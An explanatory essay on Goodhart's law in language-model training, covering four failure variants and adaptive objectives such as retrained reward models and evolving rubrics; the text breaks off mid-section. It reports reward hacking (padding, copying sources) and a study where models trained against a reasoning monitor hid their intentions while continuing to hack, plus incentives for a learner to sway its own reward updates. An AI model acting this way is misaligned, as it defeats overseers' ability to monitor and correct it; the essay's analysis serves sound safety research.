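# Which forms of Goodhart's law adaptive training objectives can reduce: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

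## Goals, proxies and four ways that optimisation separates them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a quantity that tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to school tests, crime statistics, executive bonuses and machine learning. It matters a good deal in machine learning because training optimises a number that is almost never the thing the developer wants. The number's definition usually stays fixed during training, but a developer can re-estimate the reward, change the tasks or add bonuses while the model learns. Whether such changes help depends on why the number stopped tracking the goal, which can happen in several different ways.

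### Training by reward

A language model that answers questions can be seen as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given prompt. The developer has a *goal* for those answers, such as being correct and useful to the reader, and G denotes how well an answer meets it. Computing G for the millions of answers that a training run produces is impractical, so the developer picks a measurable stand-in, the *proxy* M, and trains on that. The policy samples some answers, M is used to score them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. The general method is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

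Two common kinds of proxy are *reward models* and *programmatic verifiers*. To build a reward model, the developer asks people to compare pairs of answers and trains a second model to predict their choices. The second model outputs a single number, which is used as the reward. A programmatic verifier is a program that checks the output directly, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing the last line of a maths solution with a stored answer. A verifier tends to be reliable on what it checks, but it doesn't check everything the developer wants. For example, code can pass every test by handling only the inputs in the tests.

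Developers often add a leash. They choose a *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The objective becomes

average of M(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer, π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π produces, of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and its unit is the nat. To get a feel for the scale: a policy that draws only from the best-scoring half of the reference policy's answers sits ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, away from it. One that draws only from the best-scoring hundredth sits ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, away.

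Early in training, the proxy and the goal usually rise together. Later, the proxy may keep rising while the goal stalls or falls. This stage is called *over-optimisation*, and experiments with reward models have reproduced it many times. When the extra reward comes from behaviour that does nothing for the goal, such as writing code only to pass the tests, it is called *reward hacking*.

### Goodhart's sentence and a formal setting

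Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target monetary aggregates (different measures of the money in circulation) to help control inflation. Each bank chose the aggregate whose relationship with national income had looked the most stable. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown was worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He made the remark in a paper for a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper, in a bibliography of its research, as the first reference to the law.

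The better-known slogan, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* stresses that Goodhart was making a technical point and had no general complaint against targets. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities Goodhart had in mind can be genuine rather than chance correlations, but that they depend heavily on the institutions in force when economists collected the data.

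Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make these ideas more precise with a small formal model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The goal G(s) and the proxy M(s) each assign a real number to every possible state s of a system. A *regulator*, whoever does the optimising, cannot act on G, so picks a threshold c and permits only the states with M(s) ≥ c. Raising c means optimising harder. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

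In training, each state is an answer, and the regulator is the developer together with the training algorithm. The threshold is a simplification, because real training shifts probabilities gradually rather than excluding every answer below a cutoff. But it can still be related to the leash. If a fraction f of the reference policy's answers clears the threshold, a policy that samples only from those answers is ln(1/f) nats from the reference.

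### Regressional: the noise comes along with the goal

The simplest proxy is the goal plus an error:

M = G + noise, with the noise normally distributed.

A state with a large M probably has both a large G and large positive noise, and selecting on M does not separate them. Suppose G and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of M then comes from G, so a state's expected G is half its M. A state with M = 4, for example, has an expected G of 2.

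When the threshold c is 0, the selected states average 1.13 on the proxy and 0.56 on the goal. At c = 2 the averages are 2.64 and 1.32. At c = 4 only about one state in 430 passes, and the averages are 4.42 and 2.21. The gap between proxy and goal grows as the threshold rises, but the average goal value also increases.

For this reason Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the forum post that first separated the four variants, calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of them and also the hardest to avoid. In his running example, height correlates with basketball ability and helps players, yet the best player at the time of writing was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Someone who faces only regressional Goodhart should still pick the option with the highest proxy value, but expect its true value to be lower than the proxy suggests.

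A Bayes estimate, which corrects the proxy for its known noise, removes the disappointment. It does not usually find a better state, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an exception, in which the goal has variance 1 and the proxy equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. Suppose one option has a proxy score of M = 10.5 and another has M = −8. The first almost certainly has a goal value of 0.5, because the alternative, 20.5, is extremely improbable. By the same reasoning, the second almost certainly has a goal value of 2. The Bayes estimate therefore correctly ranks the second option higher, even though its proxy score is lower. So knowledge about the noise can sometimes improve the choice as well as the forecast, provided that the assumed distribution is roughly right and the computation is feasible, though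 neither condition is safe to assume in machine learning.

### Extremal: the old relationship runs out

Regressional Goodhart occurs even when the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation drives the system into a region where that relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds of extremal Goodhart.

In *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplified model of the goal that is accurate enough over the observed data. Their formula is M = G(s) + G′(s). It leaves G′ undefined, but the surrounding text suggests an error term that stays small in the observed region and grows outside it. For example, suppose the true goal is G(s) = s − 0.05s², and someone who has only seen s between 0 and 1 adopts the straight line M = s as a proxy. Inside that range, the error never exceeds 0.05. At s = 10, the proxy is 10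 but the goal is 5, its maximum. At s = 20, the proxy is 20 but the goal has fallen back to 0.

In a *change of regime* even a perfect fit to the observed region would not help, because something different happens beyond a boundary a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Their example is a wind gauge that under-reads once the wind exceeds the gauge's design tolerance, so damage at the top of the scale is worse than the reading implies. The two kinds call for somewhat different remedies. More careful measurement within the old range might reveal the curvature of a polynomial, but finding y requires observations from past the boundary.

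Garrabrant gives a geometrical example in which no formula changes. The proxy M and the goal G are correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a ball around the origin. An optimiser draws k points and takes the one with the highest M. As k grows, the chosen point's M and G both rise at first, but for very large k the point ends up at the far edge of the ball along the M axis, where G is 0. Suppose both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is 4, with the variances and correlation measured before the restriction. At M = 2, the boundary is far away and the expected value of G is about 1.6. At M = 3.5, the expected value would be 2.8 without the restriction, but no point inside the ball has G above 1.94. At M = 3.9, G cannot exceed 0.89. Even before the restriction, only about one point in 4,300 has M above 3.5, so the overall correlation barely reflects the problem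 at high M.

The natural defence is to optimise less hard. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a formal version called *quantilisation*, which picks an action at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution, as ranked by the proxy. If the proxy's average error over that distribution is at most e, the expected overestimate is at most e/f. With e = 0.02 and f = 0.01, that bound is 2. The KL penalty is similar, with the reference policy as the trusted distribution. Both defences require the designer to choose which distribution to trust. With quantilisation, lowering f may also appear to improve performance until it fails, possibly without warning.

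### Causal: raising the number by another route

So far the regulator has only chosen among states, but it can also intervene in the system, and then the causal structure matters. Someone who wants rain may start carrying an umbrella because umbrellas and rain occur together, but carrying one doesn't cause rain. Similarly, in Garrabrant's basketball example, a person who wants to be taller sees that height goes with skill and takes up basketball.

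Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by the point at which the regulator intervenes.

In the shared-cause case, the proxy M and the goal G both depend on some X, and the regulator sets X to its maximum. Suppose M = X + e₁ and G = X + e₂, where X has variance 1 and the two independent errors each have variance 0.5. The correlation between M and G starts at 0.67. If the regulator fixes X at 3 for everybody, M and G both average 3, which is a real gain for the goal, but their correlation drops to zero. Further selection on M then selects only for e₁. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a teacher who trains general test-taking skill in pupils who sit two correlated tests. Both scores go up, but each becomes a weaker predictor of the other.

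Optimisation can intervene on an intermediary, X, that the goal influences and that in turn influences the proxy. For example, learning shapes a pupil's answers, and the answers determine the grade. If the teacher dictates the answers, the grade rises but no longer depends on what the pupil has learned.

*On the metric itself.* The teacher changes the grades.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when the regulator understands the causal relationships involved. An engineer may know exactly how wind speed determines a windmill's output, but building many windmills in one place slows the wind that the calculation relied on. A mistaken causal model is also not enough by itself to produce causal Goodhart. If the regulator has the wrong causal model but only selects among states that arise without intervention, the mistake adds noise or makes extrapolation fail, which worsens the regressional or extremal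 problem.

### Adversarial: somebody else is optimising too

If a school board pays the same teacher by results, the altered grades belong to a different category, because the board is now the regulator and the teacher is an agent with partly different aims who knows what the board measures. Garrabrant's example of this category is an aspiring professional player who lies about his height.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents who merely anticipate the regulator's choice from agents whom the regulator has paid. The former case is close to *Campbell's law*, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who held that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the process behind it. The formulas, with R for the regulator and A for the agent, are

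M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

X is the noise in the regulator's proxy, M_R. The agent moves first and favours states where M_A, the product of its own goal G_A and X, is large. In those states, G_A and X are either both high or both strongly negative. The regulator then selects for high M_R, which favours high X (as in the regressional case) and so removes most of the states where both were negative. This leaves mostly states with high G_A, which suits the agent. If G_R, G_A and X are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between G_A and M_A over all states is zero. Among states with M_R = 4, the expected X is 2 and the correlation is about 0.94.

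When the regulator rewards results, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus M_R. Manheim and Garrabrant call the usual outcome a *cobra effect*, after a story in which British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the formal version, the agent finds a previously constant or invisible cause Y of the metric and increases it. In the story, Y is the number of farmed cobras, which had been zero. In a non-causal version, the agent only selects harder on the metric, which worsens regressional or extremal effects.

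The story is probably untrue. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) reports no evidence that it happened, and the Indian Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* treats it as a myth. The historian Michael Vann found a sounder case, from colonial Hanoi, in the colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence, France. Officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail, then noticed live rats without tails. The catchers had cut off the tails and released the rats so that they would breed.

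It is harder to say whether a model in training can itself count as such an agent, but Demski and Garrabrant give a reason not to dismiss the idea: a search over a large enough space of strategies is bound to find some adversarial ones.

### Telling them apart

To tell whether a failure is causal, Garrabrant proposes sampling states where the proxy already happens to be high, instead of intervening to raise it. If the failure goes away, it was causal. For example, if the goal is rain and the proxy is the number of people carrying umbrellas, getting more people to carry them won't make it rain, but choosing days when many people already do will find rainy days.

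Extremal and regressional failure differ in how the expected goal changes as the proxy increases. Under purely regressional error, in the normal model above, the expected goal keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy. If it starts to fall, as it does near the edge of the ball, some of the failure is extremal. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, which also explains why extremal failure is harder to predict.

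Garrabrant gives no equally clear test for the adversarial case, but one of his countermeasures suggests one. He notes that keeping the proxy secret may work against adversaries of limited ability. So if the relationship between proxy and goal holds until agents with other aims learn what the proxy is, then fails, the failure was adversarial.

These tests depend on how a high score came about, not how it looks. Suppose a reward model gives long answers high scores. It was trained on comparisons between answers of 100 to 400 words, in which raters tended to prefer the longer answer because covering more of a question takes more words. The developer then finds a long answer that scores highly but is disappointing.

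If the chosen answer was simply the longest of twenty ordinary samples, the problem is regressional. Some answers are long because they are thorough and others because they ramble, and choosing by length selects some of both. If the answer runs to 3,000 words, the problem is extremal, because it is far longer than anything the raters saw and readers may well struggle to follow it. If a decent 200-word answer grew to 350 words through repetition, the problem is causal. Its length is still within the familiar range, but the metric has been manipulated because the extra words add no content. If a company that knew that raters preferred long answers padded its model's answers to climb a public ranking, the ranking's organisers have an adversarial problem, even though the padded text might be identical to the text in the causal case.

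In reward training, the line between selecting and intervening is less obvious than these stories suggest. The policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective has π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(M(y)/β). The second factor depends on the answer only through its score, so among answers with the same score, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions, including the ratio of padded to thorough answers. An ideal optimiser therefore only selects, and by Garrabrant's test it cannot produce causal Goodhart relative to the reference policy. Actual training only approximates this optimum, and a habit of padding may be far easier to learn than a body of knowledge. To check for this, one can take answers with the same proxy score from the trained and reference policies and grade both sets with a stronger scorer, whose verdict experimenters call a *gold score*. If the trained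 policy's answers come out worse, training has found a way to raise the proxy score that the reference policy seldom used. The check is less reliable at very high proxy scores, where the reference policy produces hardly any answers for comparison.

Passing such checks early in training is only mildly reassuring. Demski and Garrabrant expect the variants to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Adversaries in particular have a reason to hold back until testing is over.

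### Is it a good classification?

A critic on LessWrong, the forum where Garrabrant's post appeared, raised three objections to the scheme. The first is that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful. The second is that it refers to agents, whereas the other categories refer to statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four are exclusive or complete. The third is that the regressional variant does not seem to be Goodhart's law, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal does not collapse, so taller players are still better on average, right up to the top of the scale.

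The last complaint is partly right, as the unit-variance example shows. The expected goal rises by half a point per point of proxy at both M = 1 and M = 4, so in that sense the regularity still holds. But the correlation falls from 0.71 over all states to about 0.27 among those with M ≥ 4, because the selected states differ so little in M. The critic knew about this effect of a restricted range and doubted that Garrabrant had it in mind. Either way, regressional error limits what a proxy can achieve but does not by itself make further optimisation harmful, so a remedy that addresses only this error should get modest credit.

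The critic later more or less accepted the mixture of agents and statistics, because no single formalism seems to fit the whole phenomenon. The critic still worried, though less, about the breadth of "adversarial", which covers several distinct failures of delegation, including reward functions whose optimum is wrong, reward functions whose local slopes are misleading, and agents who corrupt the reporting. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* divides the subject differently, into structure, function and randomness.

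Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede the point about breadth. They say that other agents create adversarial effects through the earlier mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing the system to extremes or tampering with causes. The label "adversarial" therefore identifies who produced the failure but not how. A regulator who catches an agent padding answers has to deal with both the padding and the agent, which will keep looking for other weaknesses.

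## What makes an objective adaptive, and the argument that adaptation only moves the problem

A developer who catches a policy padding its answers can change the objective and continue training, for example by using new preference labels to train the reward model to score padding lower, or by adding an explicit penalty for repetition. A single manual change like this is ordinary debugging. An *adaptive objective* makes such changes part of the training procedure. Its *update rule* uses observations of the learner during training to produce the next version of the reward, the tasks or the bonuses.

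### Four questions to ask of an objective

For any adaptive scheme, it helps to ask what changes, what information the update rule uses, whether that information includes new evidence about the goal, and what stays fixed.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme complicated enough for the questions to be useful. They train a language model to search the web and write long, cited answers to research questions. No program can check such answers, so the reward comes from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria specific to each question. A second language model scores how well an answer meets each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric has two criteria of weight 1, and an answer fully meets one and half meets the other, the reward is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

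The rubric changes during training. At each step, a third language model receives the question, the policy's latest answers, the documents the policy found and the existing criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric lacks, and negative ones for faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. If the answer above copied text, a new criterion against copying with weight −1 would lower its score from 0.75 to 0.25. The rule then measures how much each criterion's scores vary across the sampled answers, discards criteria with no variation and keeps a limited number with the largest spread.

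Whether this rule reads new evidence about the goal has a mixed answer. A retrieved document can show that a claim is false, whatever the policy tends to write. The spread of scores is evidence about the learner alone, and relying on it can have odd results. If every sampled answer copies its sources, a criterion against copying gives them all the same score, so the rule discards it. (The training algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same question, so it would have got nothing from that criterion at that step anyway.)

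We can separate the two kinds of evidence by asking whether the update would change if the developer's goal were different but the policy produced exactly the same outputs. If it would, the update is *goal-informed*; otherwise, the rule is responding only to the learner.

The initial criteria in this scheme, which a language model writes from search results before training, remain in force throughout. The judge, the model that writes the criteria, and the scoring formula also stay fixed. According to *EvoRS* (2026), recent methods adapt the criteria but generally leave unchanged the procedures that convert them into a reward. *EvoRubrics* (2026) goes somewhat further by training the rubric generator jointly with the policy. Weaknesses in the fixed parts persist through every update, so if a confident tone fools the judge, better criteria may not help much.

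### Three families

Evolving rubrics and retrained reward models, the older method, are both *re-estimated rewards*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how retraining works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the researchers train a new reward model on preferences between the latest policy's answers, then optimise a policy against it. In their experiments, a much larger reward model supplies the preferences in place of human raters.

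An *adaptive curriculum* changes which tasks the policy practises but not how they are scored. A simple one tracks the policy's success rate on each maths problem and skips problems that the policy always or never solves, since they offer no contrast between good and bad attempts.

An *intrinsic bonus* is a reward that the training code computes from the learner's own state. For example, a curiosity bonus might reward the learner for reaching situations that its predictive model gets wrong, and shrink as the predictions improve. Other bonuses reward confidence or agreement among the model's own answers.

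| Family | What changes | What the update rule reads | New evidence about the goal? | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated reward: retrained reward model | The reward model's parameters | Preference labels on current answers | Yes, to the extent that raters judge well | The raters' instructions and shared biases |
| Re-estimated reward: evolving rubric | The criteria and their weights | Current answers, existing criteria and sometimes outside documents | Partly, through the documents | The judge and the scoring formula |
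| Adaptive curriculum | The mix of tasks | Success rates or recent progress | Usually none, because success means passing the existing check | The pool of tasks and the check |
| Intrinsic bonus | The bonus that a given output or action earns | Prediction error, confidence or self-agreement | None | The formula for the bonus and any task reward |

### Things that look like adaptation

An objective with the usual KL penalty is not adaptive. The penalty on a given answer changes as the policy does, but the reference model is static, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With M, β and π_ref all fixed, training cannot change which policy is optimal. A reward for agreeing with the model's own majority answer does count as adaptive, because any policy that always repeats one answer gets the maximum reward, and the answer it settles on depends on which one it favoured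 earlier. A controller that raises β whenever the policy drifts too fast would also count, though it adds no information about the goal.

Early stopping uses the learner's progress to decide when training ends, but it does not change the target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats KL budgets and early stopping as ways to limit optimisation, and discusses retraining evaluators separately.

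A scheduled reward weight changes the target at a preset time. If the developer sets the weight on length to halve after 1,000 steps, it will halve whether or not the policy has begun to pad its answers.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) is harder to classify. It removes a random fraction of the criteria at every training step and scores all the answers to a question on those that remain. Because the selection is random, the policy cannot influence it, and it carries no information about what the policy is doing wrong. The reward is dynamic, as the paper calls it, but it does not adapt to the learner. The method might still reduce reward hacking in some other way.

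*RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric, then fixes the rubric before training starts. It criticises evolving rubrics for adapting only to behaviour that the policy has already produced. That seems fair, because a criterion against copying is added after copying has already earned some reward.

### Re-anchoring and reference resets

Between rounds of training, developers can make two changes that are easy to confuse because both involve the latest policy. *Re-anchoring* re-estimates the proxy on the current policy's outputs, as Wolf and colleagues do with fresh preference labels. A *reference reset* replaces the reference policy π_ref with a later checkpoint.

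The case for re-anchoring is that reward models tend to be reliable only near their training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them perform worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning shifts. As the policy improves, its answers drift away from the ones raters compared. New labels on current answers shift the region where the proxy is accurate towards what the policy now produces.

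*Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference for another reason. It observes that the KL term can come to dominate the loss late in training, so that the policy hardly changes. It therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarts the optimiser's internal state, but leaves the reward unchanged.

The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(M/β). If each reset makes the ideal policy from one round the reference for the next, every round multiplies by exp(M/β) again. After n rounds the result is proportional to π_ref · exp(nM/β), where π_ref is the original reference. A single round with a penalty of strength β/n would have the same optimum.

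Suppose the original reference policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 1. Each round then raises the average score by 1 and moves the policy 0.5 nats from its current reference. After four rounds the average score is 4 and the policy is 8 nats from where it began, but the last round's penalty was based on only 0.5 nats. If the reward model was reliable up to a score of about 2, the policy is now well outside that range. Re-anchoring after the second round would have given the reward model new labels on answers that scored around 2, just before the policy moved out of the reliable range.

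An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty for moving away from the original reference. It compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, which gives the same ideal policy in every round if earlier rounds have converged. The schedule did notably better than a fixed β but not as well as the resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to a good region of the reward model found in the previous round, which the schedule does not ensure. So the path the policy takes to a high score matters, as well as how far it moves from the original reference. But a reset will not correct a reward model that is wrong about the answers along that path, because it supplies no new labels.

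Many training pipelines change the policy's starting point and the KL reference together, which makes results hard to interpret. Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model every round and found that restarting the policy from its original checkpoint was more robust than continuing from the last round's policy. But the KL reference changed along with the starting point, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two improved robustness.

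### The relocation argument

Wolf and colleagues ask whether repeated retraining really resolves over-optimisation, merely postpones it, or produces a cycle in which it keeps returning in new forms. A sceptic might argue that it can't resolve it, and that the same goes for every other adaptive objective:

1. The objective changes by a rule.
2. The rule reads observable signals, which are themselves proxies for the goal.
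3. Training favours policies that move those signals in a favourable direction.
4. So the optimisation pressure that used to fall on the original proxy now falls on the rule.

Wang and colleagues come closest to making this argument in print. Developers retrain reward models, rewrite written principles and strengthen judges, then optimise the policy against the improved evaluator. The policy adapts in turn, which can "redirect or conceal the same underlying optimization pressure". Their clearest example is an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning was good at catching reward hacking in coding tasks. Once training optimised against the monitor, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

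That example supports a weaker claim than the one in the numbered argument. The policy learned to beat an improved evaluator, but it did not influence which evaluator the developers would use next. An adaptive objective could fail this way in every round, with new flaws in each version, and still improve overall if the flaws got smaller. In the numbered argument, the policy comes under pressure to influence the updates themselves, so more rounds might make things worse.

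The premise that the objective changes by a rule leaves little to dispute. One can check it by reading the training code and a record of any changes people made by hand. If people decide on repairs case by case, their judgement is part of the rule, which makes the rule harder to write down, but it can still be influenced. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### When the update rule can see the goal

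The premise that the rule uses only proxies is weakest when the signals include fresh labels of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses the extreme case, in which the person who updates the proxy sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly how good it is.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's proxy can include only J of them, where J < L. More of any attribute is better, and limited resources force trade-offs. A robot with a fixed proxy keeps diverting resources away from the attributes that the proxy omits. They prove that, under two conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low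 enough.

In the interactive version, the person inspects the state at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the robot off. The recipe is to choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*,

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

where s_i is the amount of attribute i, U is utility and C is the function that measures the use of resources. Sensitivity is roughly the extra utility per unit of resources spent on that attribute.

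Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The sensitivity of each attribute is then 1/(2s_i), so the scarcest attribute matters most. Suppose the recommender starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, with revenue as its proxy. It might first raise revenue at the expense of diversity and reach 5, 1, 5 and 7, for a total of 18. If the proxy never changes, the total eventually falls to 10, with 10 units of revenue and nothing else (taking 0 as the minimum for each attribute). But if the person switches the proxy to engagement quality when the total is 18, the recommender might give up some well-being and reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for the highest possible total of 20. The person can then switch the recommender off.

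The guarantee of improvement depends on several conditions. The robot must not waste resources; without that assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly relative to the interval between updates. Finally, it must not hinder the person's ability to change the proxy, a condition that excludes much of what worries the sceptic. The result therefore shows that adaptation can do more than move the problem when the update rule receives excellent information and nobody interferes with it.

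Real preference labels fall between that setting and the sceptic's premise. They can correct errors that the reward model makes but the raters do not. If the raters themselves like padding, though, retraining will teach the new reward model to reward it too. The problem is worse for evaluators retrained without outside information. Wang and colleagues warn that policy and evaluator may converge on shared shortcuts, a danger especially relevant to rewards for confidence or self-agreement.

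To test this premise in a particular training run, a developer could have slower, more careful judges grade a sample of the current answers, then compare their verdicts with the signals the update rule uses. If the two diverge as training continues, the policy is probably improving more at producing favourable signals than at meeting the goal. If they stay close, the signals track the goal closely, at least on the answers the policy currently gives.

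### When the policy gets no credit for later rewards

The sceptic's argument also assumes that training favours policies that influence the update rule. An answer may affect the next reward model, because raters compare the answer with another and the comparison becomes training data. But if the algorithm scores the answer only with the current reward model, the policy gets no credit for the answer's effect on the next one.

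Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define two useful terms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* from a learner that would not pick up the behaviour at above-chance rates, however much training it had. In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them guarantees that the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. The higher prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it at the next step by σ², the other number's usual variance. If σ² is greater than 0.25, this lowers the total expected error over time.

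Ordinary gradient descent, which follows only the current error, did not learn the trick. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of performance but added *population-based training*, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The trick then appeared often, because a learner that had made its own future easier scored better when learners were chosen for copying.

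This experiment changes the data rather than the reward, but the lesson applies to rewards too. Standard training against a reward model gives no credit across updates, so the incentive to influence the rule is probably hidden by default. An outer selection process can reveal it. A developer who launches a dozen adaptive runs and builds on the one with the best final score is carrying out such a process, perhaps without realizing it. Setting a learner to optimize only immediate reward is not always enough to prevent the problem. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed a related test when set up this way.

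Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive also doesn't prevent the behaviour. A policy could still influence the update rule by accident, for instance if a style that the current reward model scores highly also makes raters less careful. This would do damage, but training would not be selecting for the influence itself.

One could test for such selection by recording the sequence of rewards from one adaptive run and training a second policy on the recording. The second policy faces the same changing objective but cannot affect it. If policies that can affect their own updates reliably come to produce signals that lead to easier rewards, and policies trained on recordings do not, that would be good evidence for the sceptic's premise. Krueger and colleagues tried a related method, moving learners between copies of an environment so that they did not inherit the results of their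 own behaviour. This worked in the simple tests but not well in a simulated content recommender.

### How much of the problem moves?

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that some pressure falls on the rule, not that the pressure does as much harm there. A fixed reward model that favors length immediately rewards a policy for padding its answers. To get the same advantage from a reward model that the developer keeps retraining, the policy has to keep fooling raters who see fresh examples of the padding, which may be possible but is presumably harder.

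The natural test is to compare a fixed and an adaptive objective after the same amount of optimisation, using a gold score that neither run trains on. If adaptation only moves the problem, the gold score should stall or fall at about the same point in both runs. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds without disappearing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that adaptation only moves the problem. But the same model provided both the simulated ratings and the gold score, so every new label was accurate by construction and the sceptic's premise about proxies did not hold.

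## Extremal Goodhart: re-estimating the proxy where the policy now is

Retraining a reward model is most justified when the failure is extremal, because fresh labels on the policy's current answers address the cause directly. Whether those labels are enough depends on what they measure and how far the policy moves between refreshes.

### A tangent line that follows the policy

Suppose that a single number, s, describes the policy. It can take any value from 0 to 5, and the goal is G(s) = 2s − s². The goal is 0 at s = 0, peaks at 1 when s = 1 and falls to −15 at s = 5. The developer can't see the whole curve. At each refresh, careful labelling reveals the curve's height and slope at the policy's current position, a, and the developer adopts the tangent line there as the proxy:

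M(s) = G(a) + (2 − 2a)(s − a).

Training then moves the policy in whichever direction raises M.

The policy starts at s = 0, where the tangent is M = 2s. If the developer never refreshes the tangent, training carries the policy to s = 5, where the proxy is 10 and the goal is −15. If the developer refreshes it after every step of 0.5, the slope falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0, and the policy stops at the optimum, s = 1. With steps of 3 between refreshes, the policy jumps to s = 3, where the slope is −4, so the next step takes it back to s = 0. It then alternates forever between s = 0, where the goal is 0, and s = 3, where the goal is −3, even though the labels are as accurate as they were with steps of 0.5.

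The gap between the line and the curve is (s − a)², the square of the distance the policy has moved since the last refresh. It is 0.25 after a step of 0.5 and 9 after a step of 3. While a is below 1, the gain from an upward step of length h is h(2 − 2a) according to the line, and the curvature reduces that gain by h². The goal therefore improves as long as h is less than twice the remaining distance to the optimum. Steps of 0.4 eventually fail this condition, and the policy then alternates between 0.8 and 1.2. The goal is 0.96 at both points, only 0.04 below its maximum.

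Short steps don't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose the raters prefer high s, and every slope they report is too high by 1. With steps of 0.5, the policy now stops at s = 1.5, where the goal is 0.75, and more frequent refreshes won't bring it back to s = 1. If the refresh uses only the policy's position and redraws the same line through it, the policy goes to s = 5 as before. So this kind of re-estimation needs fresh, accurate information about the goal, and steps that are short compared with the region where each new proxy is reliable.

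Some methods try to use less new information. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a mismatch between the answers raters labelled and those the policy now gives. It refits the reward model to the current policy without collecting new data, and reports a higher final reward than standard training. But old labels can only help where the old and new answers overlap. If the policy draws only from the top-scoring 1% of the reference policy's answers, about 10 in every 1,000 labelled answers are still relevant, and none are if it writes things the reference policy never wrote. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes lightweight updates to the reward model using feedback from the policy. This feedback can show that the policy has moved, but doesn't by itself show whether the new answers are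 good.

### A forecast from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how performance on the true goal declines as a policy optimises a fixed reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the truth. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

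They measured the distance travelled as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

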